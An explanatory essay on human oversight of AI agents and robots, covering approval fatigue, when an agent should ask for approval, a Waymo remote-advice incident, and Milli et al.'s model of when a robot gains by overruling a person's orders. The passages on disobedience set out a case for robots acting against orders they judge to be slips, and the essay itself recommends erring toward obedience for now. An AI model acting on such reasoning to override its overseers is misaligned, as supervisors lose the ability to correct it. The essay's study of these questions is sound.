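Some people approve requests they have no practical way to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions went ahead with automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear its effect on the user's files. Because the study covers only failures, it can't show how often review fails, but it helps explain why people turn the requests off.

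Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. A long run of approvals therefore doesn't prove that an agent is safe. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that a better warning sign is people spending less and less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same.

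### How asking more can make a system less safe

Suppose a coding agent takes 200 actions in a session, and 10 of them, spread evenly, are dangerous. One version of the agent asks a person to approve all 200. Another asks only about the 20 most suspicious, which include 9 of the dangerous ones. Assume the person refuses 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did.

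If the agent asks about everything, the person stops 2.5 × 0.17 + 7.5 × 0.05 = 0.8 dangerous actions on average. If it asks about only 20 actions, the person stops 9 × 0.17 ≈ 1.5. The second version asks a tenth as often, and the person stops almost twice as many dangerous actions, even though the agent asks about only nine of the ten.

In general, if n requests include s(n) dangerous actions and the person catches a share h(n) of them, the number of dangerous actions stopped is

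s(n) × h(n).

Asking more often makes the system less safe when it reduces h by a larger factor than it increases s. In the example, going from 20 requests to 200 raises s by 11%, from 9 to 10, but cuts h by more than half, from 17% to 8%.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also finds that the safest policy for coding agents sends only some actions to a person. Reviewers agreed only moderately about which of 125 actions were risky (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some apparent carelessness may be honest disagreement.

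The cost rule changes when the person can only approve or refuse. A request prevents a loss only if the action is unacceptable and the person refuses it. Ignoring safe actions that the person wrongly refuses, the agent should ask when phL > c, or

p > c/(hL),

where p is the probability that the action is unacceptable and L is the loss it would cause. With L = 100 and c = 2, the threshold is 0.02 for a person who catches everything, 0.12 for one who catches 17%, and 0.40 for one who catches 5%. Each unnecessary request may also make the person less attentive to the next, so c should include some of that later harm.

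A higher threshold doesn't make it safe for the agent to act alone. More than eight dangerous actions go ahead in either version of the example. If people catch so few of them, the system needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on people. Claude Code's classifier blocks actions it classifies as risky, and the agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests making requests more informative by showing whether the user could undo the action.

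### When the helper is wrong and the agent was right

Asking for help can also cause a mistake that the agent was not making. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car asked a remote worker whether this was a school bus with active signals, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by NTSB, the US accident investigator. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended, without crashing.

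These findings are preliminary, and one incident can't show whether remote advice does more harm than good. The local school district had reported several other cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, so the cars may not have been reliable without advice either.

Under the cost rule, an agent shouldn't ask a helper who is more likely to err than it is, even when asking carries no penalty. Red trees led the 2019 blind-spot method to do the equivalent by handing all control to the human, even where the agent drove better.

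A car that does ask can avoid some of the helper's mistakes by treating the answer as evidence instead of always following it. Suppose it is 90% sure that the bus has active signals, and remote workers give the wrong answer 5% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%.

The car should therefore stay where it is and ask someone else. If a second worker independently says "No", the probability falls to about 2%.

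### When disobedience pays

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar argument about what people want. In their model, a person knows their own preferences but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot doesn't know the preferences but can infer them from the person's orders.

The robot describes each action a by a list of features φ(a), such as its speed and its comfort. The person's reward is a weighted sum θᵀφ(a), where the weights θ are their preferences. In the version without lasting consequences that the paper mainly studies, the probability that the person orders action a is proportional to

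exp(θᵀφ(a)/β).

The closer β is to zero, the more reliably the person orders the best action, while a very large β makes the orders almost random. The robot estimates θ from all the orders so far and takes the best action according to this estimate, even if the latest order was for something else.

Milli and colleagues define the autonomy advantage as the expected reward of the robot's action minus the reward of the action the person ordered, so a robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. They prove that a robot using the average of θ given all its evidence never has a negative advantage, and that it can be expected to do better than an obedient robot unless the person never errs.

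The result depends on the robot learning from many orders. If a passenger has asked for the quiet route 19 times and then asks for the noisy one on a trip that seems no different, the robot may reasonably treat this as a slip. When people err more often, the robot can eventually gain more by correcting them, but it also takes longer to learn what they want.

### Missing features favour obedience

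The proof assumes that the robot has all the features that matter to the person. Milli and colleagues tested robots with the wrong features in simulations with ten actions. Extra, irrelevant features did little harm. The robot obeyed more often than it would have with the right features, but it still did better than one that always obeyed. When features were missing, the robot obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

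The ambulance example shows why. If a supervisor tells the car to pull over, the car detects only another white vehicle. It has learned that people want to keep driving in this situation, so it treats the order as a mistake and drives on. It therefore disobeys in the very cases where the supervisor has information it lacks. More orders given beside ordinary white cars would only make it more confident.

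Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but err on the side of obedience for now. They also recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

### Testing the model before trusting it

A robot may be able to find out whether it lacks important features before it starts overruling people. Milli and colleagues propose a test for robots that use a maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the orders they have received most probable. If such a robot has received only one order, it will follow that order as long as some set of weights would make it the best choice. The test works as follows:

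1. The robot obeys its first B orders.
2. For each one, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that order had been its only evidence.
3. If the share of matches is not close to 1, the robot probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying.
4. Otherwise, it starts acting on the preferences it infers from all its orders.

Suppose a car can drive slowly, at a medium speed or fast, and it scores these options with a weighted sum of features in which speed is the only feature. The fastest option then scores highest for a passenger who values speed, and the slowest for one who dislikes it. No weight makes medium the single best choice. If a passenger keeps ordering medium speed, something the car doesn't represent must matter to them.

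In simulations with ten initial orders, a robot that used this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when no features were missing.

The test would probably not help with the ambulance. The car is unlikely to meet one within ten orders. Even if it did, someone who dislikes speed would also order the car to pull over, so the car's existing features could account for the order.

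Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use a more general test in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. It works for demonstrations and physical corrections, such as pushing a robot's arm. The robot estimates a person's preferences and its confidence that those preferences explain what the person did. If a person keeps pushing the arm towards the table, but the robot has no feature for distance from the table, it will have low confidence in every set of preferences it can represent.

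Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can sometimes explain a person's input fairly well even though it lacks the relevant feature. It then mistakes the effect of the missing feature for slight noise in the input. This is more likely when the robot can represent many possible preferences, because one of them will usually fit. Adding features, as Milli and colleagues advise, therefore makes a missing feature less likely but also harder to detect.

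Obeying an order that wasn't requested, unlike asking for one, gives supervisors no extra questions to answer. A person who intervenes without being asked has also at least noticed something, unlike someone clicking through their fifty-first request. A car can therefore rarely ask for instructions and still pull over whenever a supervisor tells it to, provided that stopping there is safe.
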